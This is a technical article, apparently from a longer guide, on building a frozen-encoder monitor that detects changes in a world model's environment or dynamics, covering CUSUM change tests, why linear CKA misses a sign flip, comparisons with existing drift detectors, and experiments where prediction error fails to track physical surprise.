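A frozen-encoder monitor is a saved encoder and predictor that run beside the learning agent and never train. Its error can rise for several reasons, but a fall can't come from the encoder remapping the new observations or the predictor learning the new dynamics.

*DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar reason for testing frozen snapshots of a classifier on a data stream. It calls a model that keeps training a "moving target", because the model may slowly fit the new data and make the change harder to detect.

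### Saving the pair and recording its normal error

An engineer can build the monitor in six steps:

1. Save the encoder and predictor once they pass the collapse tests, along with the target network if there is a separate one.
2. Run the saved pair on held-out normal episodes, and record the mean and standard deviation of its error.
3. Keep a few hundred images from those episodes as reference observations, with the latents that the saved encoder gives them.
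4. After deployment, pass every image and action that the agent receives through the saved pair, and log the error.
5. Apply a change test to the logged error.
6. After an alarm, take the further readings described below, and decide whether to save a new pair.

A frozen encoder needs the same image cropping and scaling every time, as well as saved weights. Any batch normalisation must run in evaluation mode, where it uses stored statistics. In training mode it uses statistics from the current batch, so an image's latent would depend on which other images were in the batch.

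The baseline error must be comparable to the error the monitor will compute later. In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) built a detector for a model that forecasts the load on cloud servers. In early trials, they took the baseline from training data or averaged it differently from the live error, and the alarm never went off. They fixed this by taking the baseline from validation data and averaging both errors the same way.

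The same care applies to the standard deviation. If each reading averages 25 independent errors, its standard deviation is a fifth of a single error's. Dividing by the single-error value would understate every excess by a factor of five.

### Compute and memory

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, which take up 60 megabytes at four bytes each. Training it with Adam takes about four times as much, because training also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. A saved pair therefore increases this memory by about a quarter.

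The monitor needs one encoder pass and one predictor pass per step, because the latent of each new image is reused as the starting point for the next forecast. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a training step takes about as much as three forward passes. If the agent trains once on each transition, the monitor adds about a third to the computation.

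Timings by Miao and colleagues are close to this estimate. Their forecasting model took 1.16 seconds to process 300 samples without updates and 3.37 seconds with an update at every step, so running without updates took 34% as long. Peak memory was 151 megabytes without updates and 248 megabytes with them. Their network is much smaller than most world models, so the ratio is more useful here than the absolute times.

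Running the monitor on every tenth transition cuts its computation to a tenth, but detection then takes about ten times as long. The reference observations need little storage or computation. Five hundred uncompressed 224 × 224 colour images take up 75 megabytes, and the live encoder needs to process them only when someone wants a reading.

### Four readings

A high error from the frozen pair shows that something has changed, but not how the live model has responded. Three more readings help determine that.

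| Reading | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Frozen error | The error of the saved encoder and predictor on recent transitions |
| Refit error | The error of a new predictor, trained on the saved encoder's latents for recent transitions and tested on others from the same period |
| Live error | The error of the agent's current encoder and predictor |
| Latent movement | The average squared distance between the live and saved latents of the reference observations, divided by the variance of the saved latents |

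The first three should be normalised errors, so that a live encoder can't appear to have learned by shrinking its latents.

Latent movement is 0 if the encoder has not changed. For latents with a mean of zero, it is 4 if every latent has changed sign, and 2 if the old and new latents have the same variance but are otherwise unrelated.

Only the refit error requires extra training, and the engineer can wait for an alarm before starting that training. The new predictor trains on stored latents and actions, so training doesn't require the images. For comparison, the engineer should train another predictor in the same way on the same number of normal transitions, because a predictor trained on little data will have a high error in any environment.

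DriftSurf, a method by Tahmasbi and colleagues, uses a fresh model in a similar way. When a snapshot's error suggests a change, DriftSurf trains a new classifier from scratch and later compares it with the snapshot on data that neither has trained on. If the new classifier is not clearly better, DriftSurf treats the alarm as false and keeps the old model.

In the next table, "low" means near the level in normal operation, and "any" means that the reading does not affect the interpretation.

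| Frozen error | Refit error | Live error | Latent movement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | No change that the saved latents can reveal |
| Low | Low | Low | High | Encoder drift without a change in the environment |
| Low | Low | High | Any | A fault in the live model's training |
| High | Low | High | Low | A change that the live model has not yet learned |
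| High | Low | Low | Low | A change that the live predictor has learned |
| High | Low | Low | High | A change that the live encoder may have absorbed |
| High | High | Any | Any | Saved latents that no longer support good forecasts |

To check whether the live encoder has absorbed the change, the engineer can run the earlier absorption test, which combines the old and new networks. Latent movement alone doesn't show absorption, because the encoder can drift for unrelated reasons while the predictor learns the new dynamics.

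A high refit error can mean that the environment has become more random, that its dynamics now depend on something the encoder discards, or that the encoder represents the new images poorly. A change in appearance alone can also raise the frozen error, so a "change" in this table may not be a change in dynamics.

### The reversed controls

For the earlier cart with reversed controls, a push a now changes the position from s to 0.9s − a, but the saved predictor still forecasts 0.9z + a. The table gives the readings for pushes of size 1, as raw squared errors to keep the arithmetic simple.

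| Reading | Just after the reversal | After the live predictor learns it | After the live encoder absorbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen error | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refit error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action coefficient of the refit predictor | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Live error | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent movement | 0 | 0 | 4 |

(The refit values in the first column assume that the engineer has collected enough transitions to train on.)

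The live error returns to normal in the last two columns, while the frozen error stays at 4 for as long as the motor is wired backwards. The refit predictor's weights show what is wrong with the cart, since the weight on the current position is still 0.9 but the weight on the push has gone from 1 to −1.

With longer latents, the engineer can find the action coefficients by fitting a linear model to the frozen latents:

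next latent ≈ A · latent + C · action + b

The matrix C describes what the actions do. One way to compare C before and after an alarm is to flatten both matrices into vectors and compute their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if the actions work as before and −1 if they are all reversed. If an agent has two controls and something rotates its commands by 60°, the similarity is 0.5.

This fit needs actions that vary independently of the state. Suppose the agent always pushes the cart towards the centre with a = −0.4s. The cart then follows s′ = 0.5s before the reversal and s′ = 1.3s after it. Both fits are perfect, but they can't show whether the position coefficient or the action coefficient has changed. Adding a little random variation to the pushes makes it possible to estimate the two coefficients separately.

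### Why linear CKA misses the flip

Researchers often compare latents with linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a similarity score that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Suppose the rows of the matrices X and Y hold the latents that two encoders give to the same images, with the average latent subtracted from each. Then

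CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and identical latents score 1.

If the reference observations show the cart at −1, 0 and 1, the saved latents are −1, 0 and 1 and the flipped ones are 1, 0 and −1. YᵀX is −2, and XᵀX and YᵀY are both 2, so

CKA = (−2)² / (2 · 2) = 1

CKA detects no change in the encoder, but the squared distances between the old and new coordinates are 4, 0 and 4, which average 8/3. Dividing that average by the variance of the saved latents, 2/3, gives a latent movement of 4.

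The squaring in the formula removes the sign, and CKA is also unchanged by any other rotation or reflection of the latents, or by a change in their overall scale. In the damping example, the encoder shrank its latents to about 5% of their original size. CKA would still be 1, while latent movement would be about 0.9.

Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties to compare networks trained from different random starting points, whose features have no natural order or orientation. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) also describes using CKA to compare one network with itself under different parameters. This is reasonable for checking whether the network still represents similar information, but a saved predictor, goal latent or probe depends on the actual coordinates.

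CKA can also change a lot when few latents have moved. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes an experiment that moved a single item in one of two identical sets of latents. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were just as easy to separate as before. One corrupted reference image could have the same effect in a monitor. It could also inflate the mean distance the latents moved, so the engineer should also check the median.

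CKA is still useful as a second measurement. If latent movement is high and CKA is close to 1, the encoder has mostly rotated, reflected or rescaled its latents. If latent movement is high but CKA is low, and no single image causes the low value, the encoder has changed the relations between the reference observations.

### A change test for the frozen error

One high reading may be noise, so the engineer needs a rule for adding up evidence. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which dates from 1954, first converts each error into a standardised excess:

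x = (error − normal mean) / normal standard deviation

If the normal mean is 0.10 and the normal standard deviation is 0.02, for example, an error of 0.14 is an excess of 2. The test then updates a running total S, which starts at 0:

S ← max(0, S + x − 0.5)

The 0.5 allowance stops small excesses from adding up, and normal readings, which average 0, pull the total, S, back towards 0. The test raises an alarm when S passes 5.

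The next table applies the test to two noise-free series of readings. In one, the excess stays at 2, as it would for a frozen pair after a lasting change. In the other, it starts at 2 and falls by 20% at each step, as it might for a live model that adapts.

| Step | Steady excess | Total S | Shrinking excess | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
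| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.28 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 (alarm) | 1.02 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 2 | | 0.82 | 4.22 |
| 6 | 2 | | 0.66 | 4.38 |
| 7 | 2 | | 0.52 | 4.40 |
| 8 | 2 | | 0.42 | 4.32 |

The steady excess raises an alarm at the fourth step. The total for the shrinking excess peaks at 4.40, below the threshold of 5, and is back at 0 by step 20. If the live model had adapted a little more slowly, with a factor of 0.85, its total would have passed 5 at the sixth step. Whether a test on the live error detects a change therefore depends partly on the agent's learning rate.

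Real readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 in these units. A live error like the one in the table would raise an alarm in only some runs, while the frozen error's total would keep growing until it raised one.

Noise also causes false alarms. If normal readings are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 940 readings, or every 16 hours at one reading a minute. Raising the alarm level to 8 lengthens the interval to about 19,000 readings, or 13 days, and delays detection of the steady excess only from the fourth step to the sixth. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so each reading should average over a longer stretch, such as a whole episode.

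Miao and colleagues tested a related cumulative-sum method, Page–Hinkley, and it fired only once in each of four scenarios on their main dataset. The scale of the errors may explain much of this, because they set the alarm level at 2.0 when the normal error was about 0.17 and rose by about 5% after the change. An excess of 0.0085 per step takes 235 steps to reach 2.0, and the whole test had 301 steps. They report that lower alarm levels caused false alarms before the change. Standardising the errors and averaging them over longer stretches would make the level easier to choose, although a 5% rise may still be hard to detect if the error is noisy.

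The normal mean and standard deviation should stay fixed after deployment, so that a lasting rise in error can't become part of the baseline.

A martingale test gives a stronger guarantee about false alarms. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a classifier to tell old samples from recent ones, which it can't do better than chance if nothing has changed. A running score is multiplied by 1.46 when the classifier is right and by 0.54 when it is wrong. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 100, the chance of any false alarm over the whole run is at most 1%. In simulated images from a taxiing aircraft, the test took an average of 15 samples to detect a degraded camera and 22 to detect a new airport, compared with the 13 that a classifier that was always right would need.

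Those changes began at the first sample. Hindy and colleagues' formula has no lower limit, so the score keeps falling during normal operation. After 1,000 normal samples, a perfect classifier would typically need about 330 more to raise an alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't go below 0, but it will eventually produce a false alarm if it runs long enough.

### When to take a new snapshot

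A saved pair goes out of date. After a permanent change such as a new gripper, its error may stay high, which would keep the alarm on and hide the next change. Replacing the pair with a copy of the live model solves this but can bring absorption back.

If the engineer copies the live cart model after its encoder has adapted to the reversed controls, the new pair has zero error on the miswired cart, so the monitor treats the fault as normal. Repairing the motor then raises the error to 4 and triggers an alarm.

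Frequent snapshots can also hide a slow change. Suppose a motor loses 1% of its original strength each week, and the live model keeps up. After 50 weeks, the original pair still predicts an effect of 1 for a push of 1, but the actual effect is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. A pair that the engineer replaces every week is off by at most 0.01, so its squared error never exceeds 0.0001.

DriftSurf, the method from Tahmasbi and colleagues, replaces its snapshots automatically. It divides time into windows of W steps and keeps the best-performing snapshot from each of the two most recent windows, so no snapshot is more than 2W steps old. Their analysis relies on a snapshot from before the change surviving for W steps afterwards, and DriftSurf has to detect the change in that time. This works well for a classifier, which mainly has to stay accurate, but for a monitor W must be longer than the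 slowest change worth detecting.

A safer rule is to take a new snapshot only after someone has found the cause of the alarm and accepted the new conditions as normal. The live model must pass the collapse tests again, and the engineer should run both pairs together for a while before relying on the new one. Ten copies of LeWorldModel take up only 600 megabytes, so the old pairs are easy to keep. Running the original pair once a week would be enough to reveal the weakening motor.

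If only the dynamics have changed, the engineer often does not need to copy the live model. They can keep the saved encoder and replace the saved predictor with the refit one. The reference observations and probes then remain valid, and changes in the live encoder cannot affect the monitor.

### Existing designs: testing inputs

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, divide change detectors for classifiers into those that track a model's errors and those that compare the distribution of old and new inputs. A detector that compares inputs needs no labels, but it is more prone to false alarms. One that tracks errors needs labels and can miss changes that don't affect accuracy. (A world model gets its labels for free, because the next image supplies the target.)

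Reversing the controls changes how an action affects the next image, but it may not change which images the agent sees. A detector that compares only images may therefore miss the reversal.

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed recent detector of this kind with a frozen encoder. It passes each new batch of images through a pretrained vision model from the DINOv3 family, computes the CKA between the batch's features and those of a buffer of recent images, and uses a CUSUM test to detect falls in this score. After an alarm, a vision-language model examines samples and either attributes the alarm to new kinds of object, a new visual style or image corruption, or classifies it as false.

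LargeMonitor uses CKA to compare different images under one encoder, rather than two encoders on the same images. The printed formula works only if the batch and the buffer contain the same number of images, but the buffer is much larger, so anyone rebuilding the system should check the released code.

LargeMonitor detected the boundaries between successive image-classification tasks well when the tasks contained clearly different objects, even with the smallest vision model (21 million parameters). On a dataset where only the surroundings changed, the largest model (6.7 billion parameters) was the only one with no late or missed detections. Its weights alone take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Yuan and colleagues warn that memory use and delay may rule out such models on robots.

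They also say the method doesn't need to be tuned for each dataset, but their results partly contradict this. With an alarm level of 4 times the normal spread, none of the four vision models made errors on one dataset, but all four did noticeably worse on another, where a level of 8 worked best.

Using the task boundaries had small and mixed benefits for the classifiers. In one comparison without stored images, average accuracy during training rose from 68.2% to 69.9%, but final accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.1%.

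LargeMonitor has no predictor and receives no actions, so it would detect the reversed cart only if the reversal led the agent to see different images. Its buffer also fills with new images after a change, and the score returns to normal. This works for detecting boundaries, but such a monitor can't show whether a fault is still present.

Hindy and colleagues run one test on a system's inputs and another on its outputs. A grainy camera should change only the inputs, while a new airport should change both. Together, the tests identified the right cause in all their trials. But both tests compare distributions and don't check a forecast against what happens next.

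### Existing designs: testing predictions

The closest published relative of a frozen-encoder monitor comes from Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper first posted in 2023. Their world model, DreamerV2, summarises past images and actions in a history h. It forecasts a probability distribution for the next latent from h alone, then computes a better-informed distribution P once the image x arrives. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, gives the surprise. The method treats an observation as normal if

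KL(P ‖ forecast from h) ≤ KL(P ‖ forecast from nothing) − KL(P ‖ estimate from x alone)

The right-hand side measures how much the image alone improves on a forecast made with no information. If the three divergences are 0.5, 6 and 1, the surprise of 0.5 is well below the limit of 6 − 1 = 5. If the surprise rises to 8 and the others stay the same, the method reports a change. The limit comes from the model, so the engineer doesn't have to choose an alarm level.

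The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. In a grid world, the method detected a change called Action Flip almost immediately, with an AUC of 0.991. (AUC measures how well the scores separate normal from changed transitions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Action Flip is the test most similar to the reversed controls. The method did much worse when the damping of a simulated four-legged robot changed, with an AUC of about 0.51. Detection took 90 steps on average when damping was lowered and 113 when it was raised.

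An older method in the comparison, RIQN, applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of several models. Zollicoffer and colleagues had to tune its alarm level for each group of environments, with values from 0.0000001 to 0.1. RIQN's false-positive rate still averaged 28% on simulated robots and 31% on Atari games.

The agents did not train after the change, so DreamerV2 was in effect a frozen pair. If an agent kept learning, both sides of the inequality would change, and the engineer would have to compute them from a saved copy of the model. The method also needs a model that forecasts probabilities. LeWorldModel forecasts a single latent, so a monitor built on it would need a different test, such as CUSUM.

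One of their experiments shows why the baseline episodes need variety. An agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had rarely seen the other side. When it later looked back, the method flagged a change, although the door had not changed. With training from both sides, accuracy in this environment rose from 49% to 91%.

*Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) uses two models in place of a fixed limit. A stable learner trains on all its experience, and a reactive learner trains only on a short recent window. The stable learner is normally more accurate because it has seen more data. If the reactive learner does better, the older data have probably become misleading.

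*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) states the rule as replacing the stable learner with the reactive one when the stable learner frequently gets examples wrong that the reactive learner gets right. *LUNAR* (2020) applies the idea to another type of model and compares the share of such examples among the last W with a threshold. With W = 20 and a threshold of 0.3, seven such examples would trigger the replacement.

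Paired learners matched or outperformed slower methods that used more memory on two artificial problems and three real ones, including malware detection. Tahmasbi and colleagues object that the method does not control false replacements when nothing has changed.

The frozen error and the refit error form a similar pair, except that the saved predictor doesn't train. Both predictors must use the saved encoder. In classification, the labels come from outside the models, so two learners' errors can be compared fairly. Here the encoder produces the targets, so if each predictor had its own encoder, the one with smaller latents could have a lower error without forecasting any better.

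| Design | What it tests | What stays fixed after a change | Would it detect the reversed controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LargeMonitor | Inputs | The vision model | Only if the agent sees different images |
| Hindy and colleagues' martingales | Inputs and outputs, separately | The old samples | Only if the images or outputs change |
| KL bound | Prediction | The whole world model, in the published tests | Probably, judging by the Action Flip result |
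| Paired learners | Prediction | Nothing | Yes, if both use a frozen encoder |
| DriftSurf | Prediction | Snapshots, for a limited time | Yes, if the snapshots include a frozen encoder and last long enough |
| AdaptLSTM | Prediction | The reference error | Only until the live model adapts |
| Frozen-encoder monitor | Prediction | Encoder, predictor and baseline | Yes, for as long as the fault lasts |

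## What a frozen encoder's error still cannot show

If the error of a frozen encoder and predictor rises, the cause must be in what the camera records or what the agent does, because the networks have not changed. But the error can rise when nothing important has happened and fall during an event that breaks the laws of physics. An engineer therefore has to find out what a particular model's error responds to before treating it as a measure of surprise.

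### A falling sphere, with and without support

Hristov and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of a sphere dropping towards a small platform. The platform is either solid or has a gap under the sphere, and the sphere either stops at the platform's height or falls past it.

| Platform | Sphere stops | Sphere falls past |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | Possible | Impossible |
| With a gap | Impossible | Possible |

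The sphere's stopping path is the same in both rows, and so is its falling path. If the error measured physical surprise, it would be higher for falling than for stopping when the platform is solid, and the reverse when there is a gap.

They rendered 256 versions of the scene with different sphere sizes, positions, colours and camera angles. A frozen V-JEPA 2 model received the first second of each video and predicted the latents of the next three seconds. For a given platform and appearance, both continuations start with the same images, so the model makes the same forecast for both, and any difference in error comes from what the sphere does next.

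Stopping had the higher average error with both platforms, although it was impossible only with the gap. The impossible event therefore scored 0.0069 higher than the possible one with the gap, as it should, but 0.0067 lower with the solid platform. These differences almost cancel, so an average over both platforms would have hidden them. The same reversal appeared when the researchers shifted the colours of the whole clip.

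The researchers then chose the alarm threshold that worked best on 24 separate versions of the scene and applied it unchanged to the 256 test versions.

| Platform | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| With a gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Average | 69% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on possible and impossible clips, so guessing scores 50%.)

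A different threshold would not have solved the problem. With the solid platform, the AUC was 0.083, so a possible clip had a higher error than an impossible one in about 92% of pairs. Treating low error as the sign of an impossible clip would work with the platform but fail with the gap. Interpreting the error correctly would require knowing whether something was supporting the sphere, which is what the error was meant to show.

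The experiment covers one type of scene with limited lighting and camera positions, and it doesn't explain why stopping has the higher error. It is still a counterexample to the general claim that impossible events produce larger errors.

### Wrong actions, new colours and still images

World models that receive actions might do better, so Hristov and colleagues tested three of them, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. The last two train a predictor on top of DINOv2, a frozen, pretrained vision encoder. For each of 256 episodes per task, the researchers kept the resulting image fixed and gave the predictor either the correct action or its opposite. The opposite action raised the average error in all three models.

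A colour change also raised the prediction error, and by more. The table shows the results for DINO-WM on PushT, using a hue shift and an action that change the image by about the same amount.

| Scene | Change | Error before | Error after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | Hue shifted by 60° | 0.062 | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| Moving | Opposite action | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.003 |

The error with the wrong action is twice the error with the wrong colour, but only because moving scenes are harder to predict in the first place. When each change is measured from its own baseline, the wrong colour has 16 times the effect of the wrong action.

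The size of the rise also matters for a monitor. The opposite action increased DINO-WM's error by only 1.4%, which ordinary variation could easily hide in a single reading. For LeWorldModel, the same test raised the error from 0.008 to about 0.25, a factor of 30. All three models use the action, but a monitor built on LeWorldModel would be much more likely to detect reversed controls.

LeWorldModel's error after a colour change also depends on the new colour. In PushT, the agent is blue and the block is grey. Turning the block blue in the final image raised the error by 0.49 more than turning it orange, although both edits changed the pixels by the same amount. Blue raised the error more than orange in 233 of 256 episodes.

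The earlier findings, that repeating a still frame can raise the error and shifting the hue can lower it, came from a smaller V-JEPA 2 model and 192 videos. On average, about 84% of a video's 16-frame windows had an error no higher than the average for versions that repeated a single frame. Darkening a whole window by a fifth also lowered the error slightly. This model's encoder processes all 16 frames together, so information about the target frames can reach the predictor. The results may therefore not carry over to a model that receives only past frames, but they do show that low motion and low error do not always occur together. In an earlier audit of ten similar videos, six contained a nearly motionless segment with a high error.

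### Teleported objects in LeWorldModel

The surprise evaluation by Maes and colleagues is the best positive evidence for an error of this kind. Teleporting objects raised LeWorldModel's error significantly in three environments (paired t-test, p < 0.01 in each), while abrupt colour changes did not. The teleported objects were the agent in TwoRoom, the agent and the block in PushT, and the cube in Cube.

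PLDM, a world model built on VICReg, responded significantly to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and PushT, so not all latent-prediction models are insensitive to colour.

These results are compatible with the falling-sphere experiment because the two tests require different knowledge. A model that has learned only that objects move smoothly will predict a jump badly, because the jump breaks the continuity of the object's own path. In the sphere experiment, both paths are plausible on their own, and only the platform makes one of them impossible. The scoring also differed, since Maes and colleagues compared each altered trajectory with its normal twin, while the sphere experiment also applied one threshold to every scene, as a deployed monitor must.

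The two findings on colour are harder to reconcile, because both teams tested LeWorldModel on PushT and TwoRoom. Maes and colleagues recoloured one object, and the results for the blue and orange blocks show that the choice of colour can change the response considerably. Their result may also have been non-significant because the test was too small to detect a moderate rise.

### Facts that a probe can read but distances barely reflect

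*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why an unexpected movement of the block need not raise the error, even if a probe can recover the block's position from the latent.

They took pairs of images and compared the squared distance between the two latents with the squared distance between the two physical states. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that states further apart always have latents further apart. The table compares these correlations with the accuracy of linear probes. "State head" is a version of LeWorldModel that also learns to output the true state during training. SCALE, their own method, instead trains latent distances to correlate with state distances.

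| Task | Probe R², LeWorldModel | Distance correlation, LeWorldModel | Probe R², state head | Distance correlation, state head | Distance correlation, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.923 | 0.13 | 0.984 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Reacher | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Cube | 0.811 | 0.00 | 0.992 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| TwoRoom | 0.995 | 0.41 | 0.997 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| PointMaze (steer a ball through a maze) | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

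The state head made the state easier for a probe to read on Cube and PushT but hardly changed the distances between latents. This is because a probe can amplify a weak signal, while a distance includes it at its original scale. If the latents have variance λ along one direction, that direction contributes 2λ on average to the squared distance between two random latents. Hu and colleagues call this contribution the direction's metric leverage.

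Suppose one of 192 directions encodes a cart's position with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 191 have a standard deviation of 1. A probe can recover the position exactly by multiplying the first direction by 10. But if the predicted position is off by a full standard deviation, that adds only 0.01 to the squared error.

SIGReg, LeWorldModel's regulariser, would prevent such a weak direction if it worked perfectly, because it pushes every direction towards the same variance. Even then, as in the earlier example of a puck that occupies two of 192 directions, a few physical facts would have little influence. If k of the d directions encode the state and the rest are independent of it, a formula in the proof by Hu and colleagues gives a correlation of √(k/d). For the six state variables of PushT and 192 directions, that is 0.18, close to the measured 0.13. (The formula uses ordinary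 correlation, and for TwoRoom it gives 0.10 when the measured value is 0.41, so real latents only roughly follow it.)

SCALE raised planning success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points over LeWorldModel with one of the two planners tested. Hu and colleagues did not test it as a monitor. SCALE should make the error more sensitive to the variables the engineer selects, but training it requires the true values of those variables, and other facts may account for a smaller share of the distance.

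With a frozen encoder, the engineer can more simply apply a saved probe to both the forecast and the observed latent and compare the two readings. In the cart example, this turns the latent miss of 0.1 into a position miss of one standard deviation. The probe also amplifies the predictor's ordinary errors in the direction it reads, so the comparison helps only if the predictor is normally accurate in that direction.

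Distance correlations do not reliably predict a monitor's sensitivity either, so testing the error directly is more informative than relying on them or on probe accuracy. On Cube, DINO-WM's distance correlation is 0.46 and LeWorldModel's is 0.00. In tests by Maes and colleagues, a linear probe also estimated the cube's position from DINO-WM's encoder, and its estimates had a 0.991 correlation with the true position. Yet when the cube jumped to a random place, LeWorldModel's error rose significantly and DINO-WM's did not. Hristov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with V-JEPA 2. When they predicted the error gap between impossible and possible events from the scene and simple image statistics, adding latent distances raised the R² only from 0.771 to 0.774.

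### Things the encoder never represented

Some facts are missing from the latent. Maes and colleagues tried to recover the cube's rotation about its vertical axis from three encoders. A linear probe's estimates correlated with the true angle at 0.06 for LeWorldModel, 0.06 for PLDM and 0.18 for DINO-WM. A nonlinear probe reached only 0.16, 0.11 and 0.30. If the cube began to spin differently after a push, a monitor built on any of these encoders would probably show very little.

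The effect is the same as in selective collapse, but nothing went wrong in the engineer's own training, and the effective rank would look normal. This can happen even after large-scale pretraining. DINOv2 learned from more than 100 million images, and its latents still contain little about this angle.

A quick test is to photograph or render the same scene twice, changing only the suspect variable. If the two latents are about as close as those of consecutive images of an unchanged scene, no predictor trained on that encoder's latents will reveal the variable. The engineer then needs a different encoder or another sensor, such as one that measures the joint angle directly.

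### An agent in unfamiliar territory

An agent can also raise the error by going somewhere new. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a monitor that alerts when the error of a trained DreamerV3 world model moves more than three standard deviations from its running average. The method assumes that any robot state absent from training will produce a measurable error. It therefore detects unfamiliar situations in general and can't distinguish a worn joint from a healthy robot in a new pose. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds that errors in unseen states compound when a model feeds its own forecasts back in, so a monitor that predicts many steps ahead is more prone to this problem.

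The agent's behaviour can shift even if nobody retrains it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in how states produce images, how the world responds to actions, and how a policy runs on its hardware. Quantisation is an example of the last kind. It stores a network's weights with less precision, which can alter the actions the network selects. The agent may then reach states it used to avoid, even though the dynamics stay the same.

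In the earlier example of two rooms, with average errors of 0.1 and 0.5, the engineer can correct the overall average by calculating the error separately for each room and weighting it by the time the agent normally spent there.

| Situation | Error in first room | Error in second room | Time in first room | Mean error | Mean error at the normal 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
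| Changed policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Failing motor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The changed policy and the failing motor have nearly equal ordinary means, but their corrected means are far apart. Outside a toy example, clusters of the latents saved during normal operation can replace the rooms. If a new latent is far from every cluster, the engineer has no baseline for it and can conclude only that the situation is unfamiliar.

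A fixed test routine avoids the problem more cleanly. If a robot starts from the same position once a day and performs the same short sequence of actions, its policy doesn't influence the reading. But the routine detects only faults that affect those movements.

### Four checks before deployment

**Injected changes.** The most direct check is to cause a known change and see whether the frozen encoder's error rises. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubled gravity and halved the strength of a simulated robot's motors, but applied a CUSUM test to the error of a model that keeps training. On a real robot, the engineer can weaken or rotate the commands in software, or attach a weight.

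Each change should be tested at several sizes, because a monitor that detects a dead motor may miss a weak one. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), most injected changes raised the average error, but some were indistinguishable from noise. Changes that affected the whole environment tended to produce small errors spread over many state variables, while local changes tended to produce larger errors in a few. Probe readings for individual variables can reveal a local change that doesn't show up in the average.

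To test whether changes in appearance alone raise the error, the engineer can recolour, dim or blur saved images and run them through the frozen pair again. The edits should include several colours, and should cover both whole episodes and sudden changes within an episode. If the edits raise the error as much as an injected fault does, with each increase measured from its own baseline, an alarm alone can't show that the dynamics have changed.

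**Mismatched actions.** This check also needs only saved data. The engineer keeps each pair of images, reverses the action given to the predictor and compares the rise in error with the normal spread of readings. This closely imitates a real fault, because for the earlier cart, reversing the input produces a miss of the same size as reversing the controls. The check is needed even when total error is low. When Min and colleagues trained a predictor on PushT with the encoder frozen, its long-range error fell while its relative error on the differences between actions grew.

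The engineer should fix the error threshold on one set of scenes, apply it unchanged to others, and report false alarms and misses for each type of scene. In the sphere experiment, the threshold seemed useful in one setting but flagged every normal clip in another, and the overall accuracy of 53.9% hid this difference.

Even the better setting would be impractical for continuous monitoring. If one clip in 100 showed a real violation, the gap's false-alarm rate of 37.9% would produce about 38 false alarms for every violation. An engineer would need about 300 independent normal episodes without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Clips of the same scene are not independent, because they share the lighting, background and objects that may have caused the error.
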